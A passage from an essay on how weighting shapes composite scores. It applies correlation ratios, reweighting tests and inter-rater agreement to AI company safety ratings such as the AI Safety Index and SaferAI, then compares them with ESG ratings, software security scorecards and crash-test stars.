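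This complaint is only partly right. A one-point improvement in either teaching or publications raises the total by the same third of a point. Teaching predicts the total better because good teachers also tend to be good administrators. An older measure, by the psychometricians Stanley and Wang, divides the variance of the total using each indicator's covariance with it. Publications get 23% of the variance and the other two indicators get 39% each, so the ratio of the larger share to the smaller is 1.7 instead of 2.9. Paruolo and colleagues don't use that measure because an indicator's share can be negative.

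They instead measure effective influence with Karl Pearson's correlation ratio:

Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y)

Here E(y | xᵢ) is the average total among those with a given score on indicator i, and V is the variance. Sᵢ is the proportion by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if everyone had the same score on that indicator. When the indicator and the total have a straight-line relationship, Sᵢ equals the squared correlation, as in the dean's case, but it also works for curves. The values of Sᵢ add up to 1 if the indicators are unrelated, but they can add up to more if the indicators are correlated, because two indicators can then account for some of the same variance.

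### University rankings and the Human Development Index

The mismatch is large in some well-known indices. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* (Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, 2011) gives figures for the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 ranking of 400 universities. The right-hand column rescales the correlation ratios to add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio | Share of influence |
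|---|---|---|---|
| Academics' opinions | 40% | 0.82 | 36% |
| Citations per member of staff | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| Ratio of staff to students | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Recruiters' opinions | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |

The ranking measured teaching by the ratio of staff to students, and gave that ratio twice the weight of recruiters' opinions. In practice, recruiters' opinions had more than twice as much influence as the ratio did. In the Shanghai ranking of the same year, some indicators had a weight of 10% and others 20%, but each had between 15% and 19% of the influence.

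The 2009 Human Development Index gave income a weight of one third and school enrolment only one ninth. Yet their correlation ratios, which measure each indicator's influence on the index, were 0.84 and 0.81 among the 142 countries with complete data. The index's four indicators rank countries in much the same way, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.81. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic". The 2010 version had three equally weighted components with similar correlation ratios, from 0.84 to 0.90, so the components' influence matched their weights.

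Negative correlations between components can leave one with much less influence on a composite score than its weight suggests. The Sustainable Society Index gave "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" the same weight, two sevenths each, but their correlation ratios with the overall score were 0.64 and 0.06. Some parts of the index have correlations as low as -0.62 with each other, so countries that score higher on one tend to score lower on another.

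Designers often can't give each component its intended influence by choosing better weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would achieve this in five indices. In four of them, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a country or university would lose marks for doing well on that component. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where "sustainable world" would need a weight of 41% and "sustainable use of resources" 16% to have equal influence.

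Some of the reported mismatch between weights and influence comes from how influence is measured. The correlation ratio depends on the square of the weights, so even when indicators are unrelated and have equal variance, one with twice the weight of another has four times the influence. Comparing weights directly with correlation ratios therefore shows a discrepancy in any index with unequal weights. The mismatch is most convincing where the component with less weight has more influence, as with teaching and recruiters' opinions, or where equally weighted components have very unequal influence.

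### Alternatives to the average

A weighted average is compensatory, whatever the weights, but designers can combine the scores in other ways.

A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so equal percentage changes in a score have the same proportional effect on the composite. Raising a score from 20 to 40 has the same effect as raising it from 45 to 90. In 2010 the Human Development Index became a geometric mean, the cube root of health × education × income. Its designers wanted to make it harder for a high score on one component to offset a low score on another. Paruolo and colleagues found that the change made little difference to the components' relative influence, which would also have been balanced under an ordinary average.

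A minimum rule ignores everything except the worst score. With required floors, a company must reach a certain mark on every indicator, or on some of them, before its average counts at all. Here is how each method treats Larkfield, whose scores are 90, 80, 20, 90 and 70:

| Method | Now | Incident score raised from 20 to 60 | Policy score raised from 90 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 71 | 79 | 73 |
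| Weighted geometric mean | 63 | 78 | 64 |
| Minimum | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Floor of 60 on every practice | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Fixing its incident handling raises Larkfield's average score four times as much as improving its policy does, and raises its geometric mean more than ten times as much. A better policy doesn't raise its score under the minimum rule or the floor. A staged model such as the CMM is essentially a series of floors.

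Alternatives to the arithmetic mean have drawbacks too. Under a minimum rule, a company has no reason to improve anything but its worst score, and one badly measured indicator can decide the result. A floor of 60, for example, treats a company that scores 59 the same as one that scores 5. With a geometric mean, a single zero makes the composite score zero, so zero has to mean something on each indicator's scale.

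Another approach, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, compares companies two at a time. For each indicator, the company with the better score receives the whole weight, however small its lead, and tied companies split it. The final ranking is the order with the most support across all the pairs. Under this method, weights do express importance, as Saltelli and colleagues point out, and the indicators don't need rescaling. But ignoring the size of each lead discards a lot of information. In their example of three countries, the one with the lowest income and the highest crime rate comes first because it has the best scores on unemployment, waste and inequality.

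### Reweighting the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes only letter grades for its six equally weighted domains, but readers can use its grading scale to convert them to numbers and test other weights. A B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F.

| Company | Published score | Average from letters | Geometric mean from letters | Lowest domain |
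|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The averages calculated from letter grades are all lower than the published scores, as expected if each letter's value is the minimum for that grade. The difference is enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Their grades are identical except in governance, where Alibaba has a D- and Z.ai an F. Alibaba therefore leads by 0.12 in the letter averages, but Z.ai leads by 0.01 in the published scores, so the order of the two companies doesn't support any conclusion.

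The ranks of the top three companies are much more secure. In every domain, Anthropic's letter is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than those of the other six companies. As far as the letters show, no set of positive weights can change the order of the top three or move another company above any of them.

Risk Assessment is an exception that the letter grades hide. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ there, but the institute says that OpenAI leads. A C+ runs from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's lead must be less than 0.4. Even with a lead that large, OpenAI would catch up with Anthropic overall only if Risk Assessment made up about 57% of the total and the other domains were weighted equally. A smaller change in the weights could still affect OpenAI's overall grade, since cutting Existential Safety from 16.7%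 to about 14% would raise OpenAI's overall score from 2.28 to a C+.

Lower down the ranking, the order depends more on the weights. Meta has a D- for Current Harms and Z.ai a C-, but Meta does better in four of the other five domains and ties in the fifth. Let w be the weight of Current Harms and let the other domains share the rest equally. Meta's score is 0.7w + 1.12(1 − w), and Z.ai's is 1.7w + 0.34(1 − w). Z.ai overtakes Meta when w exceeds 0.78/1.78, or about 44%. Letter grades give only approximate scores, and based on the published totals, the crossing point could be anywhere between 38% and 49%. Alibaba would pass Meta at a slightly lower weight, about 39% when calculated from the letter grades.

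A weight of 44% is high but not absurd. Someone who distrusts published commitments might well want the domain closest to measuring outcomes to count for nearly half of the score, although that domain's reliance on benchmarks is a reason to give it less weight.

The geometric mean gives six of the nine companies zero, because each has an F for Existential Safety. This reflects the grading scale more than the companies, since an F covers everything below 0.7 and nothing suggests that all six scored exactly 0. If every F counted as 0.35, the middle of its band, Meta's geometric mean would rise from 0 to 0.99. Anyone designing a score with a geometric mean would first need to define what zero means.

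### Which domains drive the total?

We can also use the letters to roughly estimate each domain's effective influence. The table below gives each domain's squared correlation with the total and, in the right-hand column, Stanley and Wang's division of the variance. Both measures treat the letters as exact and cover only nine companies, so small differences between domains don't mean much.

| Domain | Nominal weight | Squared correlation with total | Share of variance |
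|---|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing | 16.7% | 0.98 | 19% |
| Governance and Accountability | 16.7% | 0.94 | 20% |
| Safety Frameworks | 16.7% | 0.92 | 18% |
| Existential Safety | 16.7% | 0.90 | 11% |
| Risk Assessment | 16.7% | 0.89 | 19% |
| Current Harms | 16.7% | 0.67 | 15% |

Information Sharing, which mostly measures what companies publish, predicts the total score almost perfectly. Ranking the nine companies by it alone would reproduce most of the overall ranking. Current Harms predicts the total least well, and a ranking based only on it would differ from the overall ranking in several places.

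Existential Safety shows why both measures are useful. Its grades range only from F to D+, so it separates any two companies by at most about 0.2 points overall. Its squared correlation is high anyway, because the three companies that avoided an F are also the top three in everything else. Giving the domain a bigger weight to bring its share of the variance up to a sixth would be a mistake, because it would magnify small differences between companies that, according to the reviewers, all lack an explicit strategy.

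Apart from Current Harms, the domains correlate with one another at 0.85 to 0.97, even higher than in the Human Development Index, which is why reweighting changes the top of the ranking so little. The correlations may be high because some companies are better at everything, or because companies that publish more give reviewers more to reward in every domain. In the second case, the ranking would be just as stable but less informative about safety.

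### A closer race in SaferAI's ratings

The four dimensions in SaferAI's ratings are less alike, with correlations ranging from 0.37 (risk analysis and governance) to 0.91 (risk analysis and identification). *Step 6* (2019), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), warns designers not to average indicators that correlate too weakly and recommends correlations between 0.4 and 0.8. Outside that range, the results become very sensitive to the designers' assumptions. A weak correlation is not a fault in a formative score, but it makes the choice of weights matter more.

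The weighting certainly affects which company ranks first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its higher scores on risk treatment (41% to 38%) and governance (49% to 35%), but OpenAI scores higher on risk identification (32% to 26%) and risk analysis (28% to 21%).

OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic if the weights of risk identification and risk analysis rise from 25% to 28.4% each and those of the other two dimensions fall to 21.6% each. If the first two dimensions each have a weight of a, and the other two each have 0.5 − a, Anthropic's total is 47a + 90(0.5 − a) and OpenAI's is 60a + 73(0.5 − a). The totals are equal when a is 8.5/30, or 28.3%, and OpenAI's is higher when a is above that. Cutting governance alone from 25% to 19% and sharing the difference among the other three dimensions also puts OpenAI ahead. The published scores are whole percentages, so the exact weights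 at which the order changes may be slightly different.

OpenAI also scores higher, by 33.0 to 32.4, if SaferAI keeps its equal weights but uses a geometric mean, because OpenAI's scores are more even. There is no strong reason to prefer a weight of 25% to one of 28%, or one kind of mean to the other, so we can't tell from these ratings which company has the better framework. The ratings show that both are well ahead of Cohere, which scores lower than either on every dimension.

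G42's third place also depends on the weights. It ranks third because it scored 38% on governance. Meta would overtake it if governance had a weight of less than about 14%.

Stelling and colleagues note that Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in their ratings but loses to it in other ratings, which they attribute to the schemes measuring different things. Two schemes can differ less in their weights than in what they measure.

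### Testing more than the weights

A ranking that stays the same under every possible weighting can still be wrong, because the weights apply only to the indicators that the designers chose. The AI Safety Index doesn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft. Anthropic's published lead over OpenAI averages 0.38 grade points, or 2.28 in total across the six domains. If the institute added protection from theft as a seventh domain of equal weight, OpenAI would come first if it got an A and Anthropic got a D+, a gap of 2.7 points. There is no evidence of such a gap, but reweighting the existing six domains couldn't reveal one.

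Removing a domain can also matter. On the letter grades, xAI would rise from seventh to fifth without Current Harms.

Michaela Saisana and colleagues developed a more thorough test, which they published in 2005 and later applied to university rankings. The analyst lists every debatable choice in the index, such as how to fill in missing data, which weights to use, how to combine the scores and which indicators to include, and the reasonable alternatives for each. A computer then picks one alternative for each choice at random, recalculates the ranking, and repeats this thousands of times. Each company ends up with a range of ranks instead of a single one. The analyst can also use the correlation ratio to find which choice causes most of the variation and so most needs a better justification.

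Even a simple test that varies only the weights helps show how secure a ranking is. If every possible set of positive weights is equally likely, Anthropic beats OpenAI in 57% of cases in SaferAI's ratings, which is close to even. In the AI Safety Index, Z.ai beats Meta in only 7% of cases, based on the letter grades. Meta's lead is therefore fairly secure, although some reasonable people would choose weights that reverse it.

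A full analysis would also vary the scores themselves, since a single disagreement between SaferAI's assessors could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute could leave out each reviewer in turn and publish the resulting range of ranks, without revealing anyone's grades. A full analysis would also test treating missing evidence as missing instead of as a sign of poor practice, which could matter a great deal for the companies that didn't answer the survey.

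Neither organisation seems to have published an analysis of this kind. It would take much less work than collecting the evidence. It would still miss some problems, because the results depend on which alternatives the analyst considers reasonable, and the analyst cannot include indicators that have no data.

### When equal weights work well

Equal weights have a good record in prediction. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared them with expert judgement and with regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases. The figures are correlations with actual outcomes.

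| What the score predicted | Expert or student judges | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients had psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, and beat regression in two of the three cases. (Two groups of judges predicted the Illinois grades.) Even random weights did about as well as a statistical model of the judges' decisions, as long as each indicator counted in the right direction. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later endorsed the finding, writing that an equally weighted formula is "likely to be just as accurate in predicting new cases" as regression (quoted in Cook 2013, *Robustness of equal weights*).

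Different sets of weights usually give similar totals, so an analyst loses little by missing the best set. For two unrelated indicators of equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Regression weights also fit chance patterns in the data, and Dawes suggests that an analyst may need 15 or 20 cases per indicator for regression weights to do better than equal ones. The AI Safety Index has six domains, so it would need 90 to 120 companies, but it covers nine. That is too few to estimate the right weights, even with perfect data on later harm.

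Dawes's results depend on experts choosing indicators that predict the outcome and knowing whether each one is positively or negatively related to it. The analyst must also put the indicators on comparable scales, and the indicators should not be negatively correlated with one another. The AI Safety Index meets the last condition. Its letter grades share a scale but differ in variance. Standardising them wouldn't change the top three, because it would only apply another set of positive weights.

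It is much less certain that the indicators predict anything. Dawes could check a formula against students' grades. Averaging irrelevant indicators with equal weights does not make them relevant. Dawes also defended equal weights for outcomes nobody can measure, such as whether the students a university admits will have fulfilling careers. He argued that experts know roughly which qualities help, and that a formula will combine them more consistently than a committee. This is a reasonable defence of an AI safety score too, but only for indicators where it is clear whether a higher value means more safety or less. Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release presumably improves safety, but experts disagree about whether releasing a model's weights does.

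Dawes also presents evidence that people are good at choosing and judging individual indicators but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a regression using the doctors' scores for the separate features did.

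The institute's reviewers do something similar to those doctors when they read the evidence on up to ten indicators and settle on one grade for the domain. Dawes's findings suggest that the reviewers should grade each indicator and use a formula to combine the grades. SaferAI already does this, although the same findings give little reason to set its weights with half-percent precision.

Equal weights can also help people who can't agree on priorities. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The researchers then weighted the three ratings equally. The top-scoring bullet stopped attackers better than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted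 it.

The two risk ratings were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights effectively counted safety twice and stopping power once, as in the dean's example. This mattered little because the chosen bullet was both safer than the old one and better at stopping people. According to Dawes, all but eight bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, and any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

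## Do different AI safety scores agree?

Reweighting an index does not change the underlying grades, which another panel might have set differently. Organisations that rate the same companies do reach different results. If these differences are large, a company's score depends more on who rated it than on how it behaves.

### Agreement between graders

The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. A domain average of C could come from four Cs, or from two As and two Fs, in which case the average would mean very little.

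Not every reviewer grades every domain, so comparing grades across domains is risky. The institute calls Existential Safety the industry's weakest domain, but grades in that domain may be low partly because stricter reviewers graded it. Comparing companies within a domain is safer, as long as the same reviewers graded every company.

The institute could publish Krippendorff's alpha for each domain without revealing anyone's grades. This statistic, which is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, works with any number of graders and allows for missing grades:

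α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between grades that different reviewers gave the same company. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two grades in the whole set, regardless of company. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Klaus Krippendorff recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones.

Suppose one reviewer gives four companies B, C, D and F, and another gives them B, B, D and D. Cohen's kappa is only 0.33, because it treats the difference between a B and a C as complete disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.82, because the reviewers never differ by more than one grade. (This version treats the steps between grades as equal, but there is also one for ordinal scales.)

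A low alpha would show that another panel could easily have produced different grades. It wouldn't show whether the reviewers had interpreted the evidence differently or given the indicators different weights, since each reviewer chooses their own.

Readers also need a margin of error for each overall score. If four reviewers grade each domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error of a domain average is 0.3 (0.6/√4). If errors are independent across the six domains, the standard error of the overall score is about 0.12 (0.3/√6). That would be much larger than the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

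Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI settled their scoring differences by discussion, so we can't tell from the final scores how closely they agreed at first. To test reliability, a second team could score a random 100 of the 780 combinations of company and criterion without seeing the first team's results.

AI Lab Watch has only one grader, Zach Stein-Perlman, who describes the scores and weights on AI Lab Watch (2025) as "largely judgment calls".

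### Three rankings of the same companies

All three organisations published scores in July 2025, so that is the best month for comparing their ratings. The first column of the table comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), and the second from an archived copy of AI Lab Watch dated 13 July. The third column uses later figures from Stelling and colleagues, which rank the five companies rated by all three schemes in the same order as SaferAI's July ratings.

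| Company | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 27% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 17% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 1.23 | 3% | 16% |
| Meta | 1.06 | 5% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1% | |
| Microsoft | | 3% | 18% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

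where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

| Schemes compared | The five companies in all three | Every company both schemes rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch | 0.80 | 0.89 (six companies) |
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 0.70 | 0.70 (five companies) |
| AI Lab Watch and SaferAI | 0.70 | 0.81 (six companies) |

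These high correlations could be due to chance because they cover only five companies. Two unrelated rankings of five would reach 0.70 or more about 12% of the time. The result for the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch, which covers six companies, is stronger, since unrelated rankings would agree that closely less than 2% of the time.

Much of the agreement comes from Anthropic ranking first in all three scores. Among the other four companies, the correlations fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. A customer choosing between Google DeepMind and Meta would get different answers depending on which score they used.

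Rank correlations also ignore the size of the gaps between scores. SaferAI scores Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. The percentages don't share a unit, either. A reader commenting on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, a fair question about all such percentage scores.

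### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in SaferAI's ratings, but in the AI Lab Watch scores that Stelling and colleagues quote, Meta scores 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute the reversal to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework had more concrete commitments on modelling how harm could occur and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

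The category scores on AI Lab Watch support this explanation. Google DeepMind leads Meta by about 16 points in the weighted total. Nearly half of the lead comes from risk assessment, where DeepMind scored 29% and Meta 1%, and about another quarter comes from safety research, where they scored 56% and 28%. SaferAI gives no credit for test results or research papers, so it leaves out most of what separates the two companies on AI Lab Watch.

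Different weights can't explain the reversal, because Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta in all seven AI Lab Watch categories and would stay ahead under any positive weights.

In a fourth scheme, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

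Stelling and colleagues conclude that the assessments "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. This is a reasonable defence of each scheme, but it weakens the case for treating any one of them as a measure of safety practice as a whole.

Two things could justify the broader label. The first is a single underlying trait that causes good frameworks, good testing and good research, since a measure of any one would then be a rough guide to the others. Meta's results are evidence against such a trait, at least for Meta. The second is a scheme that covers all the important parts of safety practice and defends its choice of them. The AI Safety Index is meant to do this, but it can't assess protection against model theft. SaferAI's ratings aren't meant to, so "framework score" would be a better name for them.

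The distinction easily gets lost in news coverage. SaferAI had read only companies' published frameworks, but Semafor's headline, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), was about their practices.

### Agreement from shared evidence

Even when the schemes agree, they may share the same errors, because their evidence overlaps. The Future of Life Institute draws on material from both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, so an error in either one's material could also affect the Institute's scores. All three rely mainly on public documents, so a company that hid a failed safety test could mislead all of them.

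The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only disclosure, so a measure of safety practice should agree with it less closely than with other measures of safety practice. The index and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) both came out in December 2025 and have seven companies in common. But their rank correlation is 0.71, almost the same as the AI Safety Index's correlation with SaferAI in July.

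The main disagreement is over xAI, which came fourth of the seven in the safety index and last in the transparency index. Without xAI, the correlation rises to 0.89. Safer companies may disclose more, so the correlation doesn't prove that the safety index measures disclosure. But it does mean that agreement between safety scores is weak evidence that they measure safety.

### The same problem in ESG ratings

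Investors have long faced conflicting ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

AI safety scores mostly correlate with each other more strongly than ESG ratings do, but this doesn't make them more trustworthy. The AI schemes have only a handful of companies in common, and these differ widely, so agreement is easier than it is for ESG agencies, which have to rank hundreds of firms, many of them similar.

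Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories to find out where the disagreement came from:

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies judge the same subject with different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies include different subjects | 38% |
| Weights | Agencies give the same subjects different importance | 6% |

For example, one agency might judge a firm's labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases its workers bring. Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for AI safety scores. Scope explains much of the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind, but measurement seems to differ too. AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% for sharing information about risks and Google DeepMind 13%. A year later, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for Information Sharing and Google DeepMind a B-.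 xAI may have become less open in the meantime, but the institute also counts things like signing voluntary codes, which AI Lab Watch does not include in its category.

If AI safety scores resemble ESG ratings, agreeing on what counts as good testing or good incident reporting would reduce the differences between scores more than arguing about weights, which would do little.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a firm seemed to influence the scores it gave that firm in particular categories. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, since a reviewer who admires Anthropic might grade it generously in every domain. This might partly explain why most of the index's domains correlate so strongly. The institute could check whether grades in different domains match much more closely when they come from the same reviewer than when they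 come from different reviewers. If so, the reviewers' general opinions would be affecting the grades.

### Is a company improving, or has the index changed?

The Future of Life Institute presents its fourth edition as a way to track each company over time, and says it has kept the indicators largely stable. The table shows all four editions. The December 2024 figures come from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

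| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
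| Mistral | | | | 0.33 |
| *Number of indicators* | *42* | *33* | *35* | *37* |

Changes in rank can be misleading. Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.21 in the second edition, but OpenAI's rose by more, and the institute announced the results under the headline *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (Hardin, 2025). The institute had also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 between editions.

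Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the latest edition and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's score rose, but Meta would have placed fourth even with its previous score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that.

*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Meta was the only American company that didn't answer the institute's survey. In 2026 Meta answered and xAI didn't. Answering helps a company's grades, so this change may explain some of Meta's rise and xAI's fall.

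The two new indicators, for serious incidents and military use, probably explain little of xAI's decline. They affect only Current Harms, which is a sixth of the total, so that domain's score would have had to fall by about 3.1 points to cause the whole 0.52-point drop. xAI now has an F there, so it would have needed about a B before, and Kulp reports that few grades in that edition were above a C.

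Smaller changes are much harder to interpret. OpenAI's grade went from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. Replacing one of four reviewers in two domains with someone who grades half a point lower would reduce each of those two domain averages by 0.125 and the overall score by about 0.04, even if the company hadn't changed. The panel gained a new member in 2026, but nobody outside the institute knows how strictly he grades.

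New companies can distort the industry average. The average fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026, but adding Mistral accounts for about 0.12 of that drop. For the eight companies in both editions, the average fell by 0.16.

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved in the next seven. Its practices may have changed that much, but a change in how reviewers treated missing evidence or Chinese regulation could have the same effect. The institute could check for a change in grading by asking its current panel to regrade a few of the previous edition's files. When it adds indicators, it could also ask reviewers for two grades, one with the new indicators and one without. It can't calculate the grade without them afterwards, because reviewers grade whole domains.

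SaferAI's first two sets of ratings are also hard to compare, because its criteria changed between them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in 2024, but by then SaferAI had stopped counting research papers and model reports, which both companies publish in large numbers. Part of the decline may be real, since Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments. SaferAI could separate the two effects by scoring the 2024 frameworks with its current criteria.

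## Do scores for safety practice predict fewer failures?

Two scores can agree about a company and both be wrong about how safely it will behave, so testing them requires comparing them with what happens later. Besides the work on software maturity models, researchers have made this comparison for open-source software and for cars. The results for cars are much more encouraging, partly because crashes are easier to count and compare than security flaws.

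### Better practices, more reported flaws

The OpenSSF Scorecard is a program that rates the security practices of software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It checks, for example, whether a second person reviews each change, whether the project has a security policy and whether anyone still maintains it. Each check gives a score from 0 to 10. The total is an average of these scores, weighted 10 for checks that concern a critical risk, 7.5 for a high risk, 5 for a medium one and 2.5 for a low one. Like most of the scores for AI companies, it rates practices and lets high scores on some items offset low scores on others.

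*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared the total score with the number of reported security flaws in 2,422 packages of reusable code from npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). The researchers expected packages with higher scores to have fewer reported flaws, but each extra point was associated with about 0.5 more. The relationship was weak, since the total score explained only 4% of the variation in the number of flaws. The best model based on the separate checks explained only 12%, and another did worse than guessing the average for every package.

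Popularity could explain the result. The packages averaged 72 million downloads in a year, and a package with more users has more people looking for its flaws, including attackers. It may also have more developers, which earlier research linked to more flaws.

Zahan and colleagues also point out that public databases miss most flaws. For OpenMRS, a medical records system, the public record listed 11 flaws, but researchers using five techniques found 1,047. If well-run projects find and report more of their flaws, they will appear worse than projects that don't search for them.

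Another problem is that the Scorecard covered the previous 90 days of activity, while the researchers counted every flaw ever reported. A project that improved its practices after a bad year would have both a high score and a long list of flaws.

The team had scores for nearly 960,000 packages but analysed only those with at least one reported flaw. If good practices kept some packages free of reported flaws, the study would have missed that benefit.

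Even so, Zahan and colleagues recommended four practices, including code review, to reduce vulnerabilities. Their method ranked practices by how much they helped predict the number of vulnerabilities. A practice associated with more vulnerabilities could rank as high as one associated with fewer, so the ranking doesn't justify the recommendation.

### A larger study with the opposite result

*Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) covers 146,951 npm packages, including many without known flaws. Its researchers matched packages that scored above the median with lower-scoring ones of similar age, size and popularity. The higher-scoring packages had about 1.9 fewer vulnerabilities on average, but the paper's abstract gives the difference as 5.2.

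The results are less consistent for how quickly packages dealt with known flaws in the code they depend on. According to the abstract, higher-scoring packages were 217 days faster, but in the main text's matched comparison they were 75 days slower.

The two studies may disagree about the number of flaws because Zahan and colleagues counted all flaws ever reported, while the later study counted flaws that were still open, including those inherited from other packages. A careful project could have many reported flaws and few open ones. In the later study, code review on its own was still associated with more flaws, which the researchers attribute to reviewers finding more of them.

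However, part of the newer result may be circular. One of the Scorecard's checks starts each package at 10 and subtracts a point for each open vulnerability, and the researchers used this check to count vulnerabilities. The total score seems to include this check, so packages with fewer vulnerabilities would score higher even if the other practices made no difference.

The vulnerability check could affect a package's score quite a lot. The weights of the 15 checks that Zahan and colleagues list add up to 95, including 7.5 for the vulnerability check. If all 15 produced a score, ten open vulnerabilities would lower a package's score by about 0.8 points (10 × 7.5/95), and about 90% of the packages in the later study scored 3.6 or less. The 2022 study doesn't have this problem because the check found no open vulnerabilities in its packages.

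### Crash-test stars and real injuries

Euro NCAP, a European consumer programme, crashes new cars under controlled conditions and rates their safety in stars. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) checked the stars against Swedish police reports from 1994 to 2000.

The researchers studied two-car collisions so that they could compare drivers in the same crash, where speed and road conditions affect both. For each group of cars, they divided the number of crashes that injured the rated car's driver by the number that injured the other driver. A ratio below 1 means that the rated car's driver was less likely to be hurt than the other driver.

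| Rated car | Crashes | Rated car's driver severely injured or killed | Other driver severely injured or killed | Ratio | Ratio after removing the effect of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 1,227 | 754 | 816 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 135 | 146 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 127 | 208 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 31 | 48 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

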